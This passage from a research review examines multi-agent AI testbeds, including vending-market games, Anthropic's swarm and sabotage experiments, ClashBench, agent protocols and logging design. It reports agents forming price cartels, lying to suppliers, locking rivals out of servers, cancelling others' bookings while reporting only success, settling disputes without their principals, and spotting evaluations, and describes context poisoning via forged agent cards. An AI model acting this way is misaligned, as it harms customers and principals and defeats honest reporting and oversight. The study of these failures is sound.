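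Collusion appeared in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors had.

The pattern then changed with almost every release. In five games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations by the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger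 share of them concerned coordination.

The next set of games pitted Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The agents emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gives an example that closely follows the Bertrand model. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the agents $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that it punish Opus.

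Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of these games, but it also broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Counting cartels can therefore overstate the harm to customers, because a price floor that lasts an afternoon costs them little. Researchers also need to record how long each floor held and what customers paid.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, covers the newest games and reports no collusion in any of the four. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. But every model in the line-up had changed since the games with Opus 5, and collusion requires willing partners. Andon Labs would have to run Opus 5.5 against the rivals that Opus 5 faced to find out how much of the improvement is due to Opus 5.5.

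All three models still deceived suppliers, despite their better conduct towards competitors. Opus 5.5, for instance, took the prices its previous distributor had charged, lowered them by about a fifth and quoted them to a new supplier as the real ones. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

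Unlike Magentic Marketplace, the Arena has no published best outcome to compare with. A bank balance can grow because an agent buys cheaply and stocks what people want, or because it overcharges customers and ignores refund requests. Competition reduced all three models' takings in September. GPT-6 Sol ended with 27 per cent less than in its solo run, Grok 4.7 with 25 per cent less and Opus 5.5 with 12 per cent less.

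### Trading for real people

In December 2025, Anthropic had agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 volunteers, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's Slack workspace, and nobody could intervene while they traded.

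Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each volunteer's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Agents in one of the Opus runs struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers then met and exchanged the goods. The deals in the other three runs were not carried out.

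In the mixed runs, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. Over all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold the same item and paid $2.45 less when it bought. These are large differences in a market with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose which deals to make, so Opus may have gotten better prices partly by choosing better opportunities. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

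The volunteers did not seem to notice which model they had. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to reach the usual threshold of significance, but the survey was too small to rule out that people noticed.

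### Simulated money and real goods

Simulated markets let researchers repeat a run, know every customer's true preferences and allow cartels to form. But the simulation may also change how agents behave. In Vending-Bench, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Inc. Russia reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, does not think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results entirely, because he believes nobody has yet shown that current models can tell a game from real life.

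Trading real goods reveals mistakes that a formula would miss. One Project Deal volunteer ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Magentic Marketplace would have counted that purchase as a success, since it fitted his tastes and came at an acceptable price. But nobody knows the best set of trades among Project Deal's more than 500 items, so Project Deal cannot show how far the agents fell short of it.

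Real money also exposes agents to customers and costs that nobody designed. According to Futurism, a Claude agent that ran a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and compete for actual profit. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, is listed with two sales and a loss of $503. In the simulated vending business, the best models turn $500 into more than $10,000. Those simulated balances are a poor forecast of what an agent would earn on its own, although the tasks are quite different, since a vending machine on a busy street comes with customers and a new website starts without any.

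Project Deal suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The volunteers didn't know which of the four runs would count, so they had reason to state their wishes honestly for all of them. No goods changed hands in the other three runs, which were in effect simulations with real preferences, and the comparison between Opus and Haiku came from runs of this kind. Researchers could study collusion in the same way, by letting sellers fix prices for real goods in a run that nobody has to honour.

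## Shared codebases and machines as testbeds

Agents in a simulated market can act only through the tools its designers built. In several experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 alongside its pricing game, Claude agents worked with ordinary software instead. Each agent usually has its own virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files and operating system) and shares something with the others, such as a message forum, a repository that stores code and its change history, or a server that every agent can log in to.

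*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) is an independent study of programmers who each send their own agent to work on the same code. It lists four choices for the designer: when each agent acts, what it can see of the others' work, whether the agents can exchange messages, and how their separate changes become one final version. By default, each agent knows only its own programmer's request and may not know that other agents exist.

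Testbeds with working tools expose failures that games leave out, because nobody has to list the possible moves in advance. An agent with a command line can do most of what a human user could do on the same machine. It can write a program that keeps running in the background, which lets it act far more often than its underlying model generates replies. With administrator rights, it can also decide who else may use the machine. A game designer could add such moves but would have to think of them first, and including an explicit option to lock out rivals would suggest to agents that they should use it.

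A drawback of shared codebases and machines is that researchers usually can't calculate the best possible outcome, as they can for a lake or a market. Instead, they count things such as flaws found or changes accepted, and these counts are easy to misread.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a forum, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents, each assigned to a different section of the code.

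With Claude Mythos Preview as the base model, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21, almost thirteen times as many. However, the swarm used 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text), while the independent agents used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the swarm found 9.9 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 3.2, or about three times as many.

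The two groups also searched different code. The independent agents had been told to look in the core directories, but roughly half of the swarm's findings lay outside them. Excluding those findings, the swarm found about 5 vulnerabilities per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The comparison is rough because the swarm's figure still counts the tokens it spent outside the core directories, so its rate inside them must have been higher.

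Any remaining advantage might not come from coordination, because swarm agents could go wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, while independent agents had to stay in their assigned sections. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group of 45 agents with the same prompt, freedom and number of tokens as the swarm, but no forum.

Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary because they had only 12 vulnerabilities in common. But the independent agents found only 21 in total, so they added just 9 to the swarm's 266. The swarm was still finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate when it stopped. If that rate had held, it would have found about 64 more with another 6.5 million tokens.

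The base model mattered too, since a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 vulnerabilities. The task was easy to share, because an agent that misses a flaw does not affect the other agents' work.

### Swarms that build a game

Agents depend on each other much more when they write one program together. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm had a forum and a shared repository. Anthropic told some swarms only to form teams, gave others a list of teams to form, and in others had one agent act as chief executive and assign the work.

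The games were bad under all three sets of instructions. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn. But the five models tested differed in how they worked together, which the researchers tracked with two measures.

The merge rate is the share of pull requests that agents had merged by the end of the run. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, and merging it makes it part of the main version. Code sharing is the extent to which an agent works on files that others also write. If an agent wrote a fraction p of the code in a file, its code sharing for that file is 1 − p. Its overall score is an average across files, weighted by p:

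code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and 20 per cent of another scores (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.13. Without the weights it would score 0.4, so the weights keep a few small edits to other agents' files from making an agent look collaborative. A high score doesn't prove close collaboration, because an agent that wrote 5 per cent of every file it touched would score 0.95. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm.

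The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged little. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Merge rates fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for these two models. One likely reason is that the number of pairs of agents whose work can conflict rises much faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among 10 agents to 3,160 among 80.

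Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but largely because their agents avoided each other. Two changes normally conflict only if they alter the same part of a file. If one agent writes the combat system and another writes the map in separate files, both changes can merge even if the combat system never uses the map. A swarm whose agents all work this way could have a merge rate of 100 per cent and a code sharing score of zero.

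This is not necessarily a failure, since human teams also divide up files to avoid conflicts. Neither measure captures whether the parts work together, which is what matters. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, but its games also had poor results.

A game-building testbed would benefit from acceptance tests, which check whether a finished program does what someone asked for. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* has a separate set of tests for each agent's task, along with a solution known to be correct. The game-building testbed could similarly give each agent a feature to build, with tests that pass only if the feature works with the other agents' features.

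### A flooded job queue

In Anthropic's third experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent does better by asking more often, whatever the others do. If the others ask once a minute, an agent that asks 30 times per second will usually be first when a place opens. If the others already ask 30 times per second, it has to keep up, because an agent that asks once a minute will hardly ever get in. But when every agent asks this often, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle far more requests.

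Anthropic presents the flood as an example of conformity, in which copies of a model in the same situation make the same choice. But this incentive would lead different models to make the same choice too, so an experiment with only Claude agents can't show how much of the flood was due to their similarity.

It is also unclear how much work was lost. Most of the rejected requests were presumably repeats, and 117 jobs may have been close to the system's full capacity. Anthropic does not report that capacity or the number of agents. A useful comparison would be the number of jobs the same system completes when the agents take turns.

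Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules as one remedy. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents can negotiate over a scarce machine. Five coding agents each have to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, without the source code. They can learn what the program does only by running it, and only one agent can use the machine at a time. In each round, the agents bid for time from a limited budget of credits, can send each other private messages, and then vote on the order in which they use the machine.

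Kumar and colleagues first used SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, but saw several cases of agents cheating on it. Cheating would undermine a test of negotiation, because an agent that can score well without the machine doesn't need to bargain for it.

Besides bidding, the newer models traded favours, formed coalitions and sometimes gave up a better slot to keep an earlier promise. Opus 5 agents showed concern for their reputation in 30 per cent of rounds and reciprocity in 19 per cent, while four older or smaller models showed almost none of this. The behaviour also depended on memory. Among GLM-5.3 agents, coalitions formed in 27 per cent of rounds with memory and in none without it.

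Kumar and colleagues gave these agents a scheduler, a limit on how much time they could request and a single tool for requesting it, so the agents did not have to invent a queue and could not have flooded the machine as Anthropic's agents did. The researchers have not established whether the informal deals made the group better or worse off. Some coalitions favoured a partner over another agent with an equally good claim, and some alliances later dissolved into bidding wars. The realistic coding work did not always convince the agents that the situation was real. One reasoned that it was in "a negotiation exercise" and considered what the graders would check.

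### Three agents, three languages, one server

In an experiment that led to sabotage, Anthropic told three instances of the same Claude model to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. Each instance had its own virtual machine and worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. The program was on a fourth machine. At first, none of the instances knew about the others. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 per model.

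All the models quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and disguised their own code to protect it. The researchers sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended: force, where one agent won by taking away the others' access; passivity, where all but one gave up; and truce, where all three agreed to a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled.

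Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, with dozens unresolved for each model. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic attributes the older models' escalation to their failure to consider the other agents' goals. In many of the successful episodes, agents recognised that the others simply had conflicting instructions, then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

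Recording only the final outcome can miss substantial harm done earlier in an episode. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, and the agents later undid this and agreed to a truce. These episodes count as truces, although a company might still consider it a failure if its engineers were locked out of a server for an hour. Researchers could also record how long each agent was locked out and how much work it lost.

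Agents can also reach a truce without giving their principals a say. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and after it won, the others gave up their assignments. The fighting stopped, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to the people who had instructed them. Kumar and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that give up a better slot to honour a deal their principals never approved.

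The truces would have been hard to predict from tests of the same model on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in overall alignment and slightly behind Mythos Preview. It took reckless or destructive actions for its users somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. This is compatible with the 98 per cent figure for truces, since a model can be quick to use force and still agree to a truce afterwards. Both the truce figure and the single-agent tests are needed to see this pattern.

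### How far the conflict results carry

As in the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, the experimenters built the conflict into the setup, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise. No final version of the program could satisfy all three instructions, and at least some agents had full administrator rights. Running 120 episodes per model reduces the role of luck, but every episode repeats the same dispute. The outcome might change if the agents had fewer rights, or if a person answered their requests for help within a few minutes.

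Anthropic says, however, that the task was inspired by behaviour it had observed in real deployments, which makes the scenario harder to dismiss as unrealistic. But Anthropic doesn't describe the original incident, so outsiders can't judge how closely the experiment matches it. The incident may have been much milder than what happened in the testbed.

All the agents were also Claude models, so the experiment cannot show whether the fighting was specific to them. The closest independent evidence suggests it was not. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from six families, including GPT, Qwen and Claude, on 268 conflicts over shared resources. In each, an agent's task needs something another task is already using. One agent, asked to book a room for eight people, found that the only suitable room was booked for a team meeting. It cancelled the meeting and reported only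 that the booking had succeeded.

To confirm that the conflict itself was the obstacle, Xie and colleagues kept a case only if the requested task worked while the resource was free, ran into problems while the existing task held it, and worked again once the resource was released. Separate programs checked whether the requested task had succeeded and whether the existing task was still running properly.

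In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing task failed. The rate was at least 25 per cent in every combination of model and harness. It was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5, the only Claude model tested, at 25.2 per cent, and highest for Qwen3.8-Max, at 61.2 per cent. In more than three-quarters of the runs with deliberate interference, the agent had explicitly recognised the conflict, so ignorance does not explain most of the interference. Asking agents to avoid affecting existing work still left the overall rate at 38.2 per cent.

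The harness made a difference too. Xie and colleagues ran the same model on the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, another coding harness. In 17.9 per cent of these comparisons, the agent deliberately interfered in one harness but not the other. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because most cases were run only once per condition. But the result is a reason not to attribute the behaviour in Anthropic's experiment to the Claude models alone, since all of those agents worked in Claude Code.

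ClashBench does not replicate the sabotage experiment, because its existing task is an ordinary program or a booking. Neither can retaliate or negotiate, so the conflict cannot escalate or end in a truce. The conflicts are also built in, and Xie and colleagues describe ClashBench as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen. It supports the claim that agents from several developers will displace others to finish a task, but it can't show what those agents would do if the others fought back.

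No outside group appears to have repeated any of Anthropic's four experiments in full. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a similar setup, the AI Village, which is a project of the research initiative AI Digest. Its agents share a goal and have their own virtual computers, a group chat and shared documents. Kozobarich followed the daily runs as an outside observer. This is a good way to notice unexpected behaviour, but comparing models as Anthropic did would require many repeated episodes under fixed conditions.

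Replication is especially important here because Anthropic was studying its own models and chose which runs and measures to publish. The results are unflattering, especially for the older models, but outsiders would struggle to check the best one, which came from Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, only a small number of trusted partners could use that model when it was released in June. The public version, Fable 5, has the same underlying weights, but its safeguards switch the work to Opus 4.8 when they detect certain cybersecurity topics. An outside team that repeated the experiment with Fable 5 might therefore be testing Opus 4.8 just as the sabotage began.

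## Connecting agents from different developers

All the agents in Anthropic's four experiments ran on Claude models, in a setup that Anthropic controlled. If rival developers bring their own agents to a testbed, the agents need a way to find each other and exchange work, and researchers need to follow activity across the different companies' software.

Two open protocols (agreed rules for messages between programs) meet part of the first need. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, connects agents to each other. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and its first stable version came out in March 2026. A2A became a foundation project in August, as MCP already was.

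### One order through a shared testbed

Suppose a festival organiser's agent has to order 500 posters from a print shop's agent, and the two are built on different developers' models. The organiser's agent first has to find the shop's. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, each agent publishes an agent card describing what it can do and how to reach it. The testbed needs a common format for these cards and an agreed place to look for them. If the lookup fails, the log may show only that the organiser's agent bought nothing, which looks the same as a decision not to buy.

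Attackers can also forge cards. The Agentic AI Foundation describes two methods that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or examples, and these instructions end up in the prompt of the agent that reads the card.

The next step is to establish identity. A2A now supports signed cards, so the organiser's agent can check that a card came from the holder of a particular cryptographic key and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature does not show which company holds the key or whether the company is honest. The shop also needs to know who is ordering. A2A leaves this to ordinary web methods, such as an access token sent with the request. If ten agents share one token, the shop can't tell them apart in its records.

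The organiser's agent then sends its order. A2A standardises how one agent hands a task to another and gets the result back, but the agents still have to agree on what the words mean. For example, "by Friday" could mean printed or delivered by Friday.

If the shop's agent needs approval, such as for a rush charge, it can pause the task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project on agent infrastructure, explains that an agent working for another agent can then pause its own task too, until the request reaches a person. But A2A does not define what the person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. One company's agents might treat an approval as valid for an hour, while another's treat it as valid for only one charge.

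To quote a price, the shop's agent checks its paper stock through MCP, which standardises how agents list and call tools. A major revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, affects what a testbed can record (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, an agent's software opened a session with a tool server and attached the session's identifier to every later request. Now each request stands alone, so researchers can't use that identifier to group an agent's calls. A server that needs to keep information between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can give the model a reference number to pass back later. The link between those requests is then visible in the agent's inputs, but the agent can lose the number or use the wrong one.

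Dropped connections can also cause duplicate orders. Under the new rules, the agent's software must resend an interrupted request with a new identifier, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. If the server had already ordered the paper before the connection broke, it might order it again, and the log would show two purchases although the agent had decided on only one.

Payment requires another standard. Google Cloud and PayPal are adding the Agent Payments Protocol to A2A to authorise purchases. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) lists several alternatives, including one from Stripe and OpenAI and one from Visa. Visa's ties payment credentials to an individual agent and has the card network enforce spending limits. A testbed could avoid handling several payment standards by using play money in a single ledger, but then it couldn't reveal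 failures between payment systems.

Finally, someone has to use the logs to reconstruct what happened to the order. The July revision standardizes the names of MCP's tracing fields. A trace can follow a tool call from one application to the server and on to whatever the server calls next, but only if every program passes the identifiers along. If the shop's software drops them, the order and the stock check appear as unrelated events.

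### What the protocols leave out

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that large agent markets need reliable authentication and billing as well as communication protocols. The organiser can't use MCP or A2A to find out whether the shop usually delivers, or to get the money back if it doesn't.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems outside the agents to fill such gaps. Three of them concern attribution. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could reveal it when there is good reason. Certification attaches checkable claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent and can carry its certificates.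 It could also link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, which would help investigators when an agent splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

Certificates can mislead, however. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that websites with privacy policies certified by the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A testbed could check for this problem by giving certificates to some unreliable sellers and measuring how many buyers still look for other evidence.

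Tomašev and colleagues propose building reputations from verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about an agent. A marketplace could give the print shop's agent a credential for each completed order. The shop's agent would store these credentials and show them to the organiser's agent, which could verify the signatures without contacting the marketplace. The organiser's agent would still have to trust the marketplace's judgement. Each agent would also have a decentralised identifier, a name that it or its owner controls through a cryptographic key and can use on any platform. Tomašev and colleagues recommend the simplest kind, which needs no registration, for disposable agents.

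The ease of creating these identifiers is a problem for reputation. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* points out that an agent with a bad record can be replaced by a new one with no record. Suppose a seller can expect future profits of G with a good reputation, N as a newcomer and B with a bad reputation, and a new identity costs c. If it cheats and gets caught, it can keep its identity or replace it, so it loses

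min(G − B, G − N + c)

With G = $100, N = $80 and B = $10, a seller that commits fraud loses $90 if it can't change its identity. If new identities are free, it loses only $20, so a fraud that brings in $50 becomes worthwhile. Identity binding raises c, because a company can't easily become a different company. The alternative is to lower N by distrusting all newcomers, which hurts honest ones. Experimenters should therefore vary how easily agents can start again under a new identity, because a reputation system that works when this is hard may fail when it is easy.

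Chan and colleagues also discuss commitment devices, which enforce promises. The organiser could pay into escrow, where a third party holds the money until delivery. Software can release the money automatically, but only if it receives reliable confirmation that the posters arrived. Enforceable promises may also harm outsiders. In the vending game where GPT-5.6 Sol broke its own cartel, a commitment device could have kept the price of water high.

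Their remaining proposals include incident reports, ways to reverse an agent's actions, and oversight layers that let people step in. Oversight and reversal help even if few organisations adopt them, whereas an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. A testbed's operators can require every participant to use the same ID system, so they can test whether the system works, but not whether companies would adopt it.

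### ARIA's Arena

ARIA, the British research funding agency, plans to test such infrastructure under attack at a site called the Arena. According to the page for *Scaling Trust*, ARIA's programme of nearly £50 million, the Arena will be a physical site in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while red teams earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with BT6, Amodo Design and Andon Labs, which runs the vending games. It should open in early 2027.

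The programme also funds tools for the agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme's thesis, divides the work into four parts: an agent should turn its user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with other agents, find or design a protocol that satisfies it, and report back in a way the user can verify. One intended use is a contract that requires a lender's agent to prove it has deleted a customer's financial history. ARIA also wants to know whether an agent can prove the chain of its interactions, which would help people trace failures.

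In March, ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) set out plans for the Arena. ARIA did not intend to host participants' agents, require a particular agent architecture, impose a single communication protocol or guarantee equal computing budgets. This makes it easy for outsiders to enter, but an agent may win because of its base model, its harness or simply more computation. ARIA wanted to publish transcripts and results, but if teams run agents on their own machines, the Arena can record only what passes through its interfaces unless the teams share more.

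The March plan scored an agent's usefulness and security separately. This matters because an agent that never interacts with anyone leaks nothing but is useless. The plan also covered attacks on the competition itself, since participants might try to break out of the sandbox, steal other teams' code or enter under several identities to distort the leaderboard.

### When the participants are rivals

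A testbed shared by rival developers is an example of what Reid and colleagues call federated governance, so no participant can control the others' agents. Researchers used to running every agent themselves have less control in such a testbed, and therefore get less evidence.

Researchers who connect agents from different developers may lose access to the agents' prompts and reasoning. A developer may treat its system prompt as a trade secret and return only a model's answers, or a summary of its reasoning. For example, Andon Labs used the vending agents' inputs and reasoning to tell lies from mistakes. Researchers with access to neither can't make that distinction.

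The model may also change without notice. A developer can update it under the same name, or route some requests to another model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Researchers could give each agent a fixed set of test questions before and after every run. A large shift in the answers would suggest that the model had changed, but similar answers would not prove that it had stayed the same.

In ClashBench, the same model sometimes interfered with other work in one harness but not in another. If every developer uses its own harness, the testbed compares products as customers would use them, but a difference between two agents may not come from their base models. A common harness makes the models easier to compare, though it may suit one better than another. Running each model both ways would separate the effects of model and harness, at roughly twice the cost.

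Organisers also need developers' permission for their plans. A log of the full output of several frontier models would be useful training data for a competitor, so developers have reason to restrict its use in their terms. Terms that forbid attacks on a service could also rule out some of the tests a safety testbed is meant to run. Organisers would be sensible to settle these issues in writing before the first run, along with what researchers may publish if the results embarrass a participant.

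The question of who should keep the logs may be the hardest to settle. If each developer keeps its own, nobody sees the whole failure. Chan and colleagues note that someone who deploys an agent would not see the effect of an infectious prompt that their agent passes to another. The developer of the agent that caused the harm would also have a reason to withhold its records. A neutral operator could hold all the logs, but rival developers may not trust it with their prompts.

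As a compromise, developers could keep the sensitive parts and give the operator a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the entry. After a failure, the developer would disclose the relevant entries to an agreed investigator, who could check them against the hashes. This would reveal later tampering, but not whether the entries were true to begin with.

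### A minimum event record

To trace failures across developers, a testbed needs the same facts about every action, in the same format for every agent. Eight fields would cover most cases. The table's last column assumes that developers run the agents on their own machines.

| Field | What it records | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the action happened, by a shared clock | Testbed |
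| Agent | Which running instance acted | Testbed, if it issues the IDs |
| Model version | The exact base model that produced the action | Developer |
| Principal | The person or organisation the agent acted for | Whoever deployed the agent |
| Input | Everything the model had in front of it | Developer or deployer |
| Action | The message, tool call or payment | Testbed, if it passes through a shared interface |
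| Result | What changed, including errors | Testbed or tool owner |
| Cause | The earlier event that prompted the action | Harness, through trace identifiers |

Current protocols only partly identify agents. MCP, for instance, recommends but does not require that an agent's software identify itself with each request, and that information covers only the application, not the base model or the principal.

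Suppose the print shop's agent accepts the festival's order and has to buy paper from a supplier's agent, built by a third developer. The order is cancelled within a few minutes. The table shows the most relevant part of the record.

| Event | Time | Agent | Action and result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Print shop's | Asks the supplier's agent for 500 sheets | Poster order |
| 2 | 10:01 | Organiser's | Asks the shop to hold the order because the date may change | Organiser's instruction |
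| 3 | 10:02 | Supplier's | Reads the stock list and finds no paper, from a copy saved the day before | Event 1 |
| 4 | 10:03 | Supplier's | Tells the shop's agent that the paper has sold out | Event 3 |
| 5 | 10:04 | Print shop's | Cancels the poster order | Event 4 |

With the cause field, an investigator can trace the cancellation to the outdated stock list. The July revision of MCP lets servers specify how long software may reuse a saved copy, so the supplier could fix the problem by shortening that period.

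If the cause of event 5 were not recorded, either of two messages could explain why the shop's agent cancelled the order. The agent may have believed the supplier's false report, or it may have treated the organiser's request to hold the order as a request to cancel it. Both messages arrived within three minutes of the cancellation, so their times don't show which one caused it. The supplier's developer could blame the organiser's wording, and the organiser's developer could blame the stock list. Fixing the stock list would not help if the shop's agent had misread the organiser's request.

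Even if the harness records that the supplier's message triggered the next turn of the shop's agent, this doesn't prove that the message caused the agent to cancel, because the organiser's message was still in its context and may have influenced the decision. To find out, researchers would restore the exact input from just before 10:04 and run the agent several times without the supplier's message, then several times without the organiser's. They would need the input field to do this, and the model version field because an updated model might not cancel in either case.

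### Joining one testbed to another

Researchers who want to link whole testbeds have little to build on. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, part of the $10 million funding call, lists work to be funded, including infrastructure that lets testbeds interoperate and methods for logging across many agents.

MCP's tracing fields work with OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does. The Agentic AI Foundation's agentgateway project manages and monitors traffic between agents and the systems they use, and a testbed could route messages through such a gateway to record them in one place. ARIA's March plan for the Arena included MCP interfaces and a plug-in system for challenges from outside designers. These features would make it easier to add agents and scenarios to one testbed, but they would not connect that testbed to another.

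Two testbeds could share a record format more easily than they could exchange running agents. If a simulated market and a shared codebase both used the eight fields, researchers could apply the same tools to both logs and compare, for example, how far one agent's false statement spread. If a running agent moved from the market to the codebase, its memories, money and reputation might mean nothing there. The testbeds' operators would also have to agree on whether it was still the same agent, and whether promises it had made in the market still bound it.

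## How the mix of models changes the outcome

Connecting agents from several developers takes far more work than filling a testbed with copies of one model, and is worthwhile only if a mixed population behaves differently from a uniform one. The evidence so far suggests that it does, though there is much better evidence that models differ than about how they change each other's behavior.

### Copies make the same choices

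In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 copies of one model started work at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writers' workshop, more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although Anthropic gave no guidance on the subject. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

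An agent's behaviour depends on its base model, its harness and the text in its context. Two agents that share all three differ only because models pick words partly at random, so they often do the same thing even when they could do almost anything.

Similarity between agents makes errors more dangerous without making them more frequent. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. On average one agent makes it, whether or not the agents are alike. If they err independently, the chance that at least six make the mistake is about 1 in 7,000. If they always choose alike, the chance that all ten make it is 1 in 10. Testing the agents one at a time would show the same 10 per cent error rate in both cases.

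Similarity between agents can also help them coordinate. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, the ambulance got stuck because two models followed different conventions about which side to pull over to. Two copies of either model would have chosen the same side. Similarity causes failures when agents need to choose differently, such as when they pick branch names or times to use a shared machine. A testbed with only one model can therefore overstate some failures of a mixed population and understate others.

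Anthropic also had copies of the same model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all chose the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. As with the flooded job queue, the incentives might have led different models to do the same. By contrast, agents had no incentive to pick the same branch name as 17 others.

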